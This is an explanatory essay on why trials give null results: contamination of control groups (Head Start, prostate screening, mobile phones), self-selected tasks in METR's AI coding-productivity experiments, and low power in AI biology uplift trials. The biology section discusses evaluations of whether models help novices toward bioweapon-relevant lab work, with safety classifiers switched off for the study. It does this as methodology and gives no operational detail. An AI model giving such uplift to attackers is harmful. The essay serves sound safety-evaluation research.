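Assigning Head Start places by lottery could have prevented the argument over selection in the 1969 evaluation. But families who lose a lottery can still find another preschool, and if enough of them do, even a fair comparison can give a null result for a programme that works.

### The dilution formula

Suppose a lottery decides which pupils get tutoring. Tutoring adds six points to anyone's score, and without it both groups would average 60. If 90% of the winners attend the tutoring, their group averages 65.4. If 40% of the losers find tutors who are just as good, their group averages 62.4. The researcher measures a difference of three points, which is half the true effect.

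In general, if a share a of the treatment group and a share c of the control group receive the treatment, and it has the same effect on everyone, then on average

measured difference = (a − c) × effect

Winners who don't turn up for treatment lower a, and losers who get treated anyway raise c. The same arithmetic applies when control participants in a trial of an AI system use another AI system on their own.

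To detect half the effect with the same power, the researcher needs half the standard error. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so she needs four times as many people. In general, the sample must be 1/(a − c)² times as large.

| Treated in the treatment group | Treated in the control group | Share of the effect left | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 1× |
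| 90% | 10% | 80% | 1.6× |
| 90% | 40% | 50% | 4× |
| 80% | 50% | 30% | 11× |

Contamination differs from confounding in two ways. A large enough sample can reveal the diluted effect, but increasing the sample size doesn't remove confounding. Contamination also hides an amount proportional to the treatment's effect, so it hides nothing when the treatment has no effect.

### Where the control children went

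In 1998 Congress ordered a national evaluation of Head Start. *Head Start Impact Study* (Puma, Bell and colleagues, 2010) describes the resulting trial of 4,667 three- and four-year-olds who applied to 383 centres with more applicants than places. In 2002 a lottery decided which children could enrol. The researchers let the other families seek places elsewhere, because preventing them would have been impractical and unethical. The table shows where the children were the following spring.

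| Setting | Four-year-olds, Head Start group | Four-year-olds, control group | Three-year-olds, Head Start group | Three-year-olds, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head Start | 77% | 14% | 84% | 18% |
| Another centre | 11% | 35% | 7% | 25% |
| Other care | 3% | 11% | 2% | 19% |
| Parents only | 9% | 40% | 7% | 38% |

About 60% of the control children were in some kind of child care, and nearly half were in a centre. That care may have been worse than Head Start. Morris, Connors and colleagues (2018), in *New Findings on Impact Variation From the Head Start Impact Study*, note that more than two thirds of the Head Start group were in high-quality settings, compared with a quarter of the control group, though they call the measure of quality limited.

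At the end of the first year, the Head Start group was ahead on several tests of language and literacy. Among the four-year-olds, the significant differences ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 standard deviations. By the end of first grade, only one cognitive difference remained in each age group: 0.09 in vocabulary for the four-year-olds and 0.08 in oral comprehension for the three-year-olds. Puma and colleagues considered the evidence for both only suggestive. The Administration for Children and Families' *Third Grade Follow-up to the Head Start Impact Study* reports very few effects of any kind by the end of third grade. Education Week (2012) quoted Grover Whitehurst of the Brookings Institution as concluding that "there are not any impacts."

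### Two questions about the same programme

People who ask whether Head Start works may want to know whether it is better than no preschool, or whether it is better than what families would otherwise use. For the second question, the control group was not contaminated, because those children received the care their families could find without a Head Start place. Puma and colleagues say their design answers this question. A parent whose only alternative is to keep a child at home needs a comparison with no preschool.

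With this distinction in mind, Kline and Walters (2015, *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*) reanalysed the data for 3,571 of the children. The offer of a place raised average test scores by 0.168 standard deviations in the first year and Head Start attendance by about 68 percentage points. They divided the effect on scores by 0.68 and estimated that attending Head Start raised scores by 0.247 standard deviations.

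That figure still combines two comparisons. About 34% of the children who attended Head Start because of the offer would otherwise have gone to another preschool, and the rest would have stayed at home. In a later version of the paper, Kline and Walters (2016) put the effect at 0.370 compared with home care (standard error 0.088) and −0.093 compared with other preschools (standard error 0.154).

The dilution formula gives the same answer for home care if we assume all preschools are equally good. About 90.5% of the children with an offer attended some preschool, as did 45.1% of those without one. Dividing 0.168 by the gap of 0.454 gives 0.37.

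The lottery alone does not justify these separate estimates, because nobody can observe which children in Head Start would otherwise have attended another preschool. Kline and Walters inferred this from how different kinds of families responded to the offer, and had to assume that unrecorded differences between families affected their choices and scores in the same way in every group. They report that another team, using a different method and only a vocabulary test, also found a substantial effect compared with home care, though a smaller one (0.21). The comparison with other preschools is a null result, with a 95% interval from about −0.39 to 0.21, so it doesn't show that Head Start and other preschools are equally good.

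Many of the children came from other preschools where the government was already subsidising many of the places, so savings on those subsidies offset part of Head Start's cost. Kline and Walters calculated that Head Start roughly breaks even if one ignores these savings, and that its benefits are nearly twice its costs if one counts them. They measured the benefits as future earnings, projected from first-year test scores, so the result depends on the early gains raising earnings even if the scores later converge.

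### Does contamination explain the fade-out?

Contamination of the control group explains part of the decline in Head Start's measured effect on the three-year-olds. The control children could apply to Head Start again the next year, and half of them were enrolled by the following spring, compared with 63% of the original Head Start group. About 90% of each group attended some kind of centre. The effect of the original offer fell from 0.194 standard deviations in the first year to 0.087 in the second, mostly because so many control children were now in Head Start. After correcting for this, Kline and Walters estimate an effect of 0.278 in the first year and 0.245 in the second. By kindergarten, however, the gain had disappeared, with a corrected estimate of −0.027.

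For the four-year-olds, contamination can't explain the fade-out. They started kindergarten after one year, so the gap between the groups in Head Start attendance could no longer change. A fixed gap dilutes the effect by the same proportion every year, yet the corrected estimate fell from 0.213 to −0.022 in kindergarten and was 0.081 in first grade.

Contamination makes the later results less precise. In first grade, the corrected 95% intervals included zero, but also effects of up to 0.2 standard deviations for children who had entered at four and 0.3 for those who had entered at three. Kline and Walters therefore consider the evidence for complete fade-out less definitive than the uncorrected figures suggest.

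Researchers disagree about how much the alternatives matter. Bitler, Hoynes and Domina found no evidence that they explain much of the difference between this study's results and the larger gains at Perry Preschool, a small programme in Michigan in the 1960s. They think Perry's gains were larger partly because its pupils started with low skills. In a review, Gibbs (2026, *Early Learning Across Decades*) gives more weight to the alternatives and points out that several reanalyses found larger effects for children who would otherwise have been with parents or relatives. Nobody has followed the children in the trial beyond third grade. Studies of earlier generations sometimes found benefits in adulthood without lasting gains in test scores, so the null results at age eight or nine may be weak evidence about the rest of their lives.

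### Screening for prostate cancer

A trial of cancer screening had a similar problem, but its estimate was in the wrong direction. Between 1993 and 2001, the Prostate, Lung, Colorectal and Ovarian (PLCO) trial randomly assigned 76,693 American men to annual prostate screening or usual care. Screening included a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein often elevated in men with prostate cancer. *Mortality Results from a Randomized Prostate-Cancer Screening Trial* (Andriole, Crawford and colleagues, 2009) reports that 85% of the screening group had the PSA tests they were due. But 40% of the control group also had PSA tests in the first year, and 52% did in the sixth.

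Contamination looks worse if one counts men who had ever had a PSA test, including before the trial. Shoag, Mittal and Hu (2016), in *Reevaluating PSA Testing Rates in the PLCO Trial*, found that this was close to 90% of the control group. Neither figure is a perfect value for c, because a single test is not the same as annual screening.

After 13 years, 158 men in the screening group and 145 in the control group had died of prostate cancer. The death rate in the screening group was 1.09 times the rate in the control group, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 1.36. At face value, this excludes a 25% reduction in deaths. But if 85% of the screening group and 46% of the control group were screened, a true reduction of 25% would appear as only about 11%, which is just inside the interval.

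The European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer (ERSPC) had less contamination and found 21% fewer deaths from the disease after 13 years. In *Reconciling the Effects of Screening on Prostate Cancer Mortality in the ERSPC and PLCO Trials*, Tsodikov, Gulati and colleagues (2017) examined whether the two trials disagreed. For each group in each trial, including the control groups, they estimated how far testing had brought forward the average diagnosis. They estimated that each year of this "lead time" lowered the risk of dying from prostate cancer by 7% to 9%. That implied a reduction of 25% to 31% for the European screening group and 27% to 32% for the American one, compared with no screening.

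More men died in PLCO's screening group than in its control group, and dividing that increase by a positive number can't turn it into a reduction, so this doesn't show that PLCO found a benefit after all. The American figure depends on assuming that a year of lead time saves as many lives in both trials, and most of the evidence that it saves any comes from the European data. Tsodikov and colleagues tested for a difference between the trials and found none (p-values of 0.37 to 0.47), but that is another null result, and the PLCO interval is so wide that the test could easily have missed a real difference.

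Lead time is also an imperfect measure of benefit, as the researchers acknowledged. Screening finds some cancers that would never have caused harm, so a group can gain lead time without gaining years of life. Critics of the European trial have argued that men in its two groups received different treatment once they had cancer. If that explains some of the reduction in deaths, the reanalysis has wrongly attributed that part to screening. The safest conclusion is that PLCO does not confirm the European result but does not contradict it either, because it compared organised screening with the frequent testing American men were already getting.

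### Dividing by (a − c)

Researchers can correct for dilution by dividing the measured difference in outcomes by the difference in the share treated (a − c), as Kline and Walters did. After a lottery, the two groups would have done equally well, on average, if nobody had been treated. If the offer has no effect of its own, any difference beyond chance must come from the extra people treated in one group. This condition fails if, for example, the offer encourages parents in a way that helps their child even though they keep the child at home. If the treatment helps some people more than others, the result is the average effect on those whose treatment depended on the draw, provided that winning a place puts nobody off the treatment.

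The correction does not make a null result significant. In the first-year Head Start results, it raised the estimate from 0.168 to 0.247 and the standard error from 0.021 to 0.031, so the estimate was about eight standard errors from zero before and after. If an estimate is zero, the correction leaves it at zero and widens its confidence interval.

Brookings' *Does Head Start work?* claims that the initial official reports did not account for families who did not follow their assignment. But Puma and colleagues say their report includes estimates adjusted for children who declined a place and control children who got into Head Start anyway. That adjustment leaves children who attended other preschools in the comparison, so the reanalyses could still add information.

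Removing the control-group children who attended other preschools would undo the random assignment, because their families chose those preschools. Kline and Walters found that these children had scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher than the rest before the study began. Without them, the control group would be weaker and Head Start would look better than it is.

Brookings cites a member of the study's advisory panel who said that some directors were bypassing the lottery's random assignment. The two groups had similar recorded characteristics, which is reassuring, but a director might have chosen children for reasons that nobody recorded.

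Any such bias matters more after the correction. When the groups differ for reasons other than chance, the result is

corrected estimate = effect + bias ÷ (a − c) + chance error ÷ (a − c)

where the bias now means only the difference between the groups that would exist if nobody were treated. Suppose 90% of the pupils who volunteer for tutoring attend, 40% of their classmates have private tutors, and the volunteers start two points behind. If tutoring adds six points, the measured difference is 3 − 2 = 1, and the corrected estimate is two points, still far below six. If tutoring is useless and the volunteers start two points ahead, the correction doubles a false benefit from two points to four.

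### Mobile phones and brain tumours

*Use of mobile phones and risk of brain tumours* (Frei, Poulsen and colleagues, 2011) had a contaminated comparison group and no random assignment. It compared 358,403 people in Denmark who had taken out a mobile-phone subscription by 1995 with the rest of the adult population studied. Tumours of the brain and central nervous system were about equally common in both groups. The ratio of the rates was 1.02 for men (95% interval 0.94 to 1.10) and 1.02 for women (95% interval 0.86 to 1.22).

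The subscription records did not show who used company-paid phones, so the researchers excluded about 200,000 corporate subscriptions from the subscriber group. The people who used those phones were probably among the heaviest users in the country, but they counted as non-subscribers unless they also had a personal subscription.

Corporate users made up less than a tenth of the comparison group of more than two million people, although critics often cite their inclusion as the study's main flaw. If each of them had the same extra risk as a private subscriber, including them would have hidden less than a tenth of the effect. It would have hidden more if the risk rises steeply with use. People who first subscribed after 1995 probably matter more, because they also counted as non-subscribers and most Danes had a mobile phone by the end of follow-up in 2007. The study therefore largely compares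 long-term phone users with people who had used phones for less time.

Nobody knows the right value of (a − c) here, but suppose it was 0.2. Dividing by it would turn the 2% excess among men into 10%, with an interval from roughly −30% to 50%. That interval allows only for chance. People who bought mobile phones in the early 1990s also differed from those who didn't, and the researchers adjusted for income and education but could not adjust for everything. If some remaining difference made early subscribers 3% less likely to develop or be diagnosed with a tumour, dividing by 0.2 would increase that bias to 15%.

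If phones cause brain tumours, contamination would have hidden part of the effect, but the same records would also have shown little difference if phones were harmless. Suppose that in a study without confounding and with a clean control group, an estimate of zero would favour no effect by a likelihood ratio of 100 to one. If contamination halves the expected difference, the ratio falls to about three to one. It gets closer to one as the two groups' treatment becomes more alike, but contamination alone can't push it below one and so can't turn a null result into evidence that the treatment works.

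## What is lost when the sample is unrepresentative

Even with random assignment and a proper control group, a study can give a null result that is wrong for the people or tasks its readers care about. Two experiments on whether AI tools speed up software developers show how this can happen when participants choose which of their tasks to include.

Whether AI tools speed up programming matters for AI safety because much of AI research is programming. If the tools make AI researchers much faster, more powerful systems could arrive before anyone is ready to test or control them. A trustworthy null result would be some reassurance that this speedup is not yet happening.

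### Two experiments with developers

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, ran the first experiment in early 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 open-source developers, who listed tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Over 246 tasks, those where AI was allowed took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

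Becker and colleagues found that AI slowed developers down, which is not a null result, and METR (2025) worried that readers would conclude that AI tools are useless in general. The slowdown was larger on the tasks developers knew best, so the result is consistent with large gains on small or unfamiliar projects.

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) reports the results of the second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. The 57 developers, 10 from the first experiment and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, contributed more than 800 tasks. As in the first experiment, they described each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, and recorded how long it took.

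| Experiment | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both results from the second experiment are null. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complains that people were sharing the −18% as proof of an 18% productivity boost, which METR had not claimed. It would be just as wrong to read the −4% as proof that AI makes hardly any difference.

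METR calls its data an unreliable signal, mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from them. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. Some were also less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI for it, and one developer finished none of those tasks.

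### Why randomizing the tasks doesn't help

Developers chose which tasks to submit, and each submitted task was then randomly assigned to a group that allowed AI or one that did not. The two groups are therefore comparable, and the estimate is unbiased for tasks like those submitted. But tasks that developers held back are in neither group, and a larger sample chosen the same way would still omit them.

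The average over all the work is

average saving = share submitted × saving on submitted tasks + share withheld × saving on withheld tasks

Suppose developers submit 70% of their work to the experiment, measured by how long it would take without AI. If AI saves 4% of the time on that work and 50% on the rest, the average saving is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 50%, or about 18%. The experiment would correctly estimate 4% for the submitted work, but that is less than a quarter of the average saving across all work.

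| Share of work withheld | AI saves 20% on withheld work | AI saves 50% on withheld work | AI saves 90% on withheld work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| 30% | 9% | 18% | 30% |
| 50% | 12% | 27% | 47% |

Nobody knows which row applies, because METR's "30% to 50%" is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, not the share of tasks they withheld. METR says only that the selection seems to affect a minority of developers and of tasks, which limits the bias. The same formula applies to developers who refused to take part, if we count all their work as withheld.

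Unfinished tasks cause a different problem, because developers abandoned them after the coin flip. Suppose a developer gives up on difficult tasks when she can't use AI but completes them when she can. The tasks she finishes without AI will then be easier on average, and AI will look less useful than it is. Becker and colleagues adjusted for how long developers had expected each task to take. The same adjustment here would remove some of the bias, but not the bias from tasks that turned out to be harder than expected.

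### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR thinks the estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. It would be if AI saves the most time on the tasks the developers withheld. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, a 90% saving.

But these are developers' guesses, and in the first experiment their guesses were wrong by about 40 percentage points. If they withheld tasks on which they expected AI to save 50%, and it really saved 10%, the average in the example would be 6% instead of 18%. They may also have withheld some tasks because they are tedious without AI, rather than slow. Domenic Denicola, a developer in the first experiment, found that AI made repetitive tasks more fun but did not think it made them faster.

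The estimate can still be a lower bound if developers exaggerate, as long as AI helps more on the tasks where they expect more help. TFD, an independent blogger, tested this in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), using forecasts developers made before the coin flip. AI saved about 12% on tasks where they had expected it to save at least an hour and 5% on the others, compared with 6% overall. This difference is only weak evidence for METR's argument, because TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference, and did not calculate how much of the difference could be due to chance. Long tasks are also more likely to pass a cutoff based on the amount of time saved, even if developers expect AI to save only a small share of the total.

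TFD also estimated the effect for each developer, and the largest saving was 25%. The overall saving would be about 20% if half the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the ones AI helped most. TFD chose these assumptions to favour AI and says they can't truly correct for the missing data. The 20% figure isn't an upper limit either, because the developers who refused to take part may gain more than anyone who agreed.

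METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which could have pushed the estimate either way. METR believes the cut made the selection worse. A developer who expects to lose hours by working without AI has less reason to do so for $50. But low pay may also have deterred busy experts on large, mature projects. If AI still helps them least, as the first experiment suggests, losing them would make AI look more helpful. The pay cut also makes it harder to tell from the two experiments how much AI tools improved between them.

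The time records are also unreliable. Many developers now use agents, AI systems that work through a task with little supervision, and do something else while they wait. Some told METR they found it hard to say how long such a task had taken. Counting all the time the agent ran would make AI look slower than it was, and forgetting the minutes they spent checking on it would make AI look faster. Some also said that whether they could use AI affected the quality of their finished work or how many tests they wrote.

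METR is probably right about the direction of the error, because so many developers stayed out of the study or withheld tasks based on what they expected from AI. But "lower bound" sounds too strong, since even for the submitted tasks, the confidence intervals include AI making developers up to 9% slower.

### Tasks that people choose to do with AI

A study of tasks for which people chose to use AI has the opposite selection bias. *Analyzing coding agent transcripts to upper bound productivity gains from AI agents* (METR, 2026) examined 5,305 records of seven staff members using a coding agent in January 2026. A language model estimated how long the tasks would have taken without AI. The staff appeared to be between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with AI, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound, partly because people tend to use AI where they expect it to help.

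The seven staff were not in the developer experiment, so the two studies don't give limits for the same people. The transcript study also suggests that METR's usual design misses gains from running several agents in parallel, because it has developers complete one task at a time. The staff member with the largest apparent gain typically had more than two agents running at once.

A representative set of tasks is also hard to define, because AI changes which tasks people do. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pieces of code, each taking an hour. With AI, each piece of code takes half an hour, so she now writes four documents and eight pieces of code a day. The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, which makes her 33% more productive. The new day's work would once have taken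 12 hours, which makes her 50% more productive. If she divides her time sensibly, the increase in the value of her work is somewhere between the two.

In METR's more extreme version, AI makes writing code five times as fast, and the figures become 67% and 200%. The engineer might now spend hours on tools that were not worth building by hand. One METR staff member reported that 3.5 of the eight tasks they reviewed would not have been done without AI. If the tasks missing from the experiment are like these, the 18% in the example is too high an estimate of how much more useful work developers can do, even if every time saving is real.

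METR has not published another trial since February 2026, according to its *Notes* and *Investigación*, the Spanish version of its list of main research. It has published a survey, *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (METR, 2026), in which 349 technical workers typically thought AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and made them three times as fast. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and AI enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own employees, who knew how badly developers had judged their speed in the first experiment, reported the smallest gains in value.

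None of these samples represents the people who matter most for the safety question, the researchers at leading AI companies. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled how much research each person at the AI company Anthropic can do. The argument starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did in 2021–2024. Others at METR disagree, and Kwa accepts that the estimate would fall to around a twofold increase if AI-written code were 1.83 times as long for the same functionality. A null result from volunteers on open-source projects using late-2025 tools can't resolve this disagreement.

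METR is considering paying more for shorter, more intensive experiments, giving everyone the same tasks, and assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. The last design would reduce the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but even more developers might refuse to take part, and the experiment would have less statistical power.

### When a null result carries over

The formula for the average saving shows what a null result needs in order to apply to people or tasks outside a study. The error from leaving them out is

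missing share × (effect on those missing − effect on those studied)

An unrepresentative sample does not bias the estimated effect if the effect is the same in the people sampled and the people left out, however much the two groups differ in other ways. Suppose a lottery for tutoring leaves out rural schools, where pupils score ten points lower on average. If tutoring has no effect in rural schools either, the null result still holds. It does not hold for rural pupils if tutoring helps them, perhaps because they have no other source of help.

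A null result also applies to people outside the sample if the effect does not vary with whatever kept them out. A developer who misses an experiment because she is on holiday probably gains about as much from AI as one who takes part, but a developer who refuses to take part because she works much faster with AI probably gains more. A study in which students stand in for malicious actors is harder to judge, because skill and motivation may change how much AI helps.

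Researchers can check whether an effect varies between groups within a study, but finding no difference is another null result, often a weak one. The gap between −18% for METR's returning developers and −4% for its new ones is about one standard error, so chance could easily explain it, but the data are also compatible with AI helping the returning developers far more.

If the effect varies with something the researchers recorded, they can reweight the results to match the target population. Suppose AI reduces the time spent on unfamiliar projects by 20% and increases the time spent on familiar ones by 20%. A study with equal amounts of each would find no effect on average, but a company with 80% of its work on unfamiliar projects would save 12% of its time. Reweighting would reveal this only if the study included both kinds of project, because it can't recover the effect on a kind of task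 that nobody submitted.

Researchers could learn about developers who refuse to take part by raising the pay in stages. If the estimated time saving stayed near zero as more reluctant developers joined, the result would more plausibly hold for those still refusing too. If the saving grew, the remaining refusers would probably save even more time.

Researchers can put an upper limit on how much the missing tasks matter without knowing AI's effect on them, because AI can't save more than 100% of the time on any task. To double the speed of work, AI would have to save half the time overall. The interval for METR's new developers extends to a saving of 15% on submitted tasks. If that interval is sound, a doubling is possible only if at least 41% of the work is missing, even if AI cuts the time for that work to zero. For the returning developers, whose interval extends to 38%, the minimum is about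 19%. METR could estimate the missing share by asking participants to list the tasks they withhold and how long each would take by hand, which wouldn't require anyone to do those tasks without AI.

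## What trials of AI help with biology have ruled out

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. In a biology study, one group attempts a task with AI and the internet while a control group has only the internet, and the difference between their results is the uplift. Researchers run these studies because AI might teach untrained people the skills to make a biological weapon. A developer can cite a null result as a reason to release a model, so it matters how large an uplift the study could have missed.

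The largest laboratory trial so far had random assignment and, as far as anyone knows, very little contamination of its control group. It found no significant difference between the groups, but its main result is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate.

### Plans on paper

Two studies from early 2024 involved no laboratory work. In one, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research institute RAND had about a dozen three-person teams plan an attack on paper, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Experts rated how workable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

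Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-aided Biological Threat Creation*, randomly assigned 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to answer questions with or without GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

RAND concluded that the models of the time could not help plan a biological attack, but a comparison of a dozen teams can't establish that. The AI critic Gary Marcus objected to OpenAI's statistical correction for multiple comparisons. Such a correction makes false alarms rarer but real effects easier to miss, and in a safety test, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake.

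Other critics doubt that written tasks measure the right thing. For *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had run uplift studies. Many considered such tasks a highly dubious stand-in for a realistic threat. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue that describing a dangerous experiment is very different from carrying it out, because beginners mostly lack skill rather than knowledge. If they are right, a study that uses written tasks could miss help that matters in the laboratory, or find help that would make no difference there.

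### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in a real laboratory in summer 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, they worked alone with harmless materials on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no technical instruction.

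The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The companies had switched off the safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI, and the researchers had registered their main outcome in advance. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, but they had no authority over the design.

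That outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI may have made success about a quarter as likely, or more than two and a half times as likely.

### Why 153 people were not enough

The precision of a ratio like this depends mainly on how many people succeed, not on how many take part. If a and b are the numbers of successes in the two groups, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is approximately

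√(1/a − 1/77 + 1/b − 1/76)

With four and five successes, the standard error of the log ratio is 0.65. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction multiplies or divides the ratio by about 3.6, which gives nearly the same interval as the more accurate method Hong and colleagues used.

If AI doubled everyone's chances, each success would be about twice as likely to come from the AI group, so we would expect that group to have six of the nine successes. It would still have four or fewer about one time in seven. The likelihood ratio for no effect over a doubling is only about 2.5 to one, whereas most of the null results that Perneger and Gayet-Ageron examined in medicine had ratios above ten.

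The researchers had expected many more people to succeed. They planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, while experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27% respectively. The table shows how precise the trial would have been if more people had succeeded and AI had made no difference.

| Successes in each group of 76 | Approximate 95% interval around a ratio of 1 |
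|---|---|
| 5 (close to the actual result) | 0.30 to 3.3 |
| 9 (the forecasters' rate for the internet group) | 0.42 to 2.4 |
| 14 (the researchers' planned rate for the internet group) | 0.51 to 1.95 |
| 38 (half of each group) | 0.73 to 1.4 |

If participants had succeeded at the rate the researchers planned for, the trial would have barely ruled out a doubling. At the actual rate, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling if AI had no effect, a trial would need about 460 people in each group, six times as many as this one had.

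The result is more informative in percentage points. The difference between the groups was −1.4 points, with an interval from roughly −10 to 7, so the trial ruled out the 22-point gain its researchers had planned for. A gain of about seven points remains possible and would mean about 70 more successes per thousand novices. There is no consensus on how much uplift is too small to matter, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. Without an equivalence margin, this outcome can't fully support their statement that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion."

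### Signs of a smaller benefit

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025).

Hong and colleagues are a little too confident in concluding that AI improved performance on this task. Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which count only results in AI's favour, and the researchers did not adjust for testing several tasks. The second analysis also excludes people based on their attendance, which came after the lottery. But the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and 64 people in each group met the attendance requirement, so attendance probably does not explain much of the difference.

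After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the five tasks in a statistical model. It gives a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in this interval. Its upper limit matches that of the interval for the main outcome by coincidence.

The model's estimate for the core sequence is 1.32, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate is higher because the model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so better results on the easier tasks raise the estimate for the harder ones. That assumption is reasonable if AI helps in much the same way throughout, but less so if it explains routine procedures well and makes mistakes on technical details, as the participants' chat records suggest it did. Other versions of the model gave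 similar overall estimates but differed on individual tasks.

The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people appear at many of the steps, and anyone who reaches a late step must have passed the earlier ones. When the researchers analyzed progress on each task separately, they estimated the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%.

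Together, these results make a modest benefit more likely than none. They are also a reason not to conclude from the main outcome that there was no effect, since a study that counts only people who finish can't detect help that gets people only partway.

### Keeping AI away from the control group

It is hard to give a control group internet access without AI, because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results and anyone can open a chatbot at home. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people with experience running uplift studies in biology and other fields. One expected cheating to be a much bigger problem than in drug trials, where people in the control group usually have no way to get the drug.

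Active Site gave participants laptops and phones to use in the laboratory and blocked all known AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines. It also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read online forums but not post questions. It told them not to study the tasks at home, but could not enforce this.

In a survey at the end, four of the 76 people in the internet group reported using AI, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Excluding them did not change any conclusions. Even if all four had received the full benefit of AI, the dilution formula implies that about 95% of the effect would remain.

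Some people in the control group may have used AI without admitting it. If a third of the group had secretly received the full benefit, a true doubling would have appeared as a ratio of 1.5. So much hidden benefit seems unlikely, because they would have had to learn at home what the AI group could ask about at the bench. Practitioners in the interviews suggested an "amnesty" after a study ends, during which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Researchers can then exclude the affected data, although the comparison is then no longer purely random.

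Little or poor use of AI by the treatment group can hide an effect in the same way. Two people withdrew without using it, and some others hardly used it. About 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong. Everyone had received four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group.

Participants who used AI more did not do significantly better at growing cells, and Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between the amount of AI use and success. But the trial randomly assigned access to AI, not the amount of use, so this null result comes from a weak, non-randomized comparison. People who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit. The interval for the odds ratio is also wide, from 0.71 to 2.73.

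As with Head Start, the right control group depends on the question. Researchers need a control group without AI to measure how much AI helps in total, and McCaslin and colleagues describe studies that try to create one by recreating the online resources of 2023. If the question is how much a new model adds, the control group should have access to the models already available.

The second comparison, with the previous model, can hide a large total increase. Suppose five models in a row each make success 1.3 times as likely as the model before. A trial of Active Site's size would probably give a null result for every step, but the five steps together would make success 3.7 times as likely. A practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this the "boiling frog" problem.

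### Other people, later models and other routes

In the Active Site trial, 81% of participants were undergraduates and half studied biological subjects. They stood in for real attackers, whom researchers cannot recruit. An attacker might be more determined, have more than eight weeks, or know much less biology.

Skill with AI could affect uplift too. A practitioner from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might show little uplift and then succeed after six months of learning to use the tools. People who already know some biology may also gain more, because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. The experts in the OpenAI study gained more than the students, though chance could explain the difference.

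Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI's effect varied with reasoning ability or with experience of biology or AI. But they could check this only on the task of growing cells, with 153 people, so large differences remain possible.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available only in about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using the result to estimate the worst that current AI could do. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Repeating such a trial is slow and expensive because, unlike a set of test questions, it needs new participants for each model.

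Some readers of these studies want to know what would happen if a company released a model and users spent several years getting better with it. One interviewee complained that readers often confuse this with how good people are at using AI now. A trial can measure people's current skill directly, but it provides only a starting point for predicting what would happen after years of practice.

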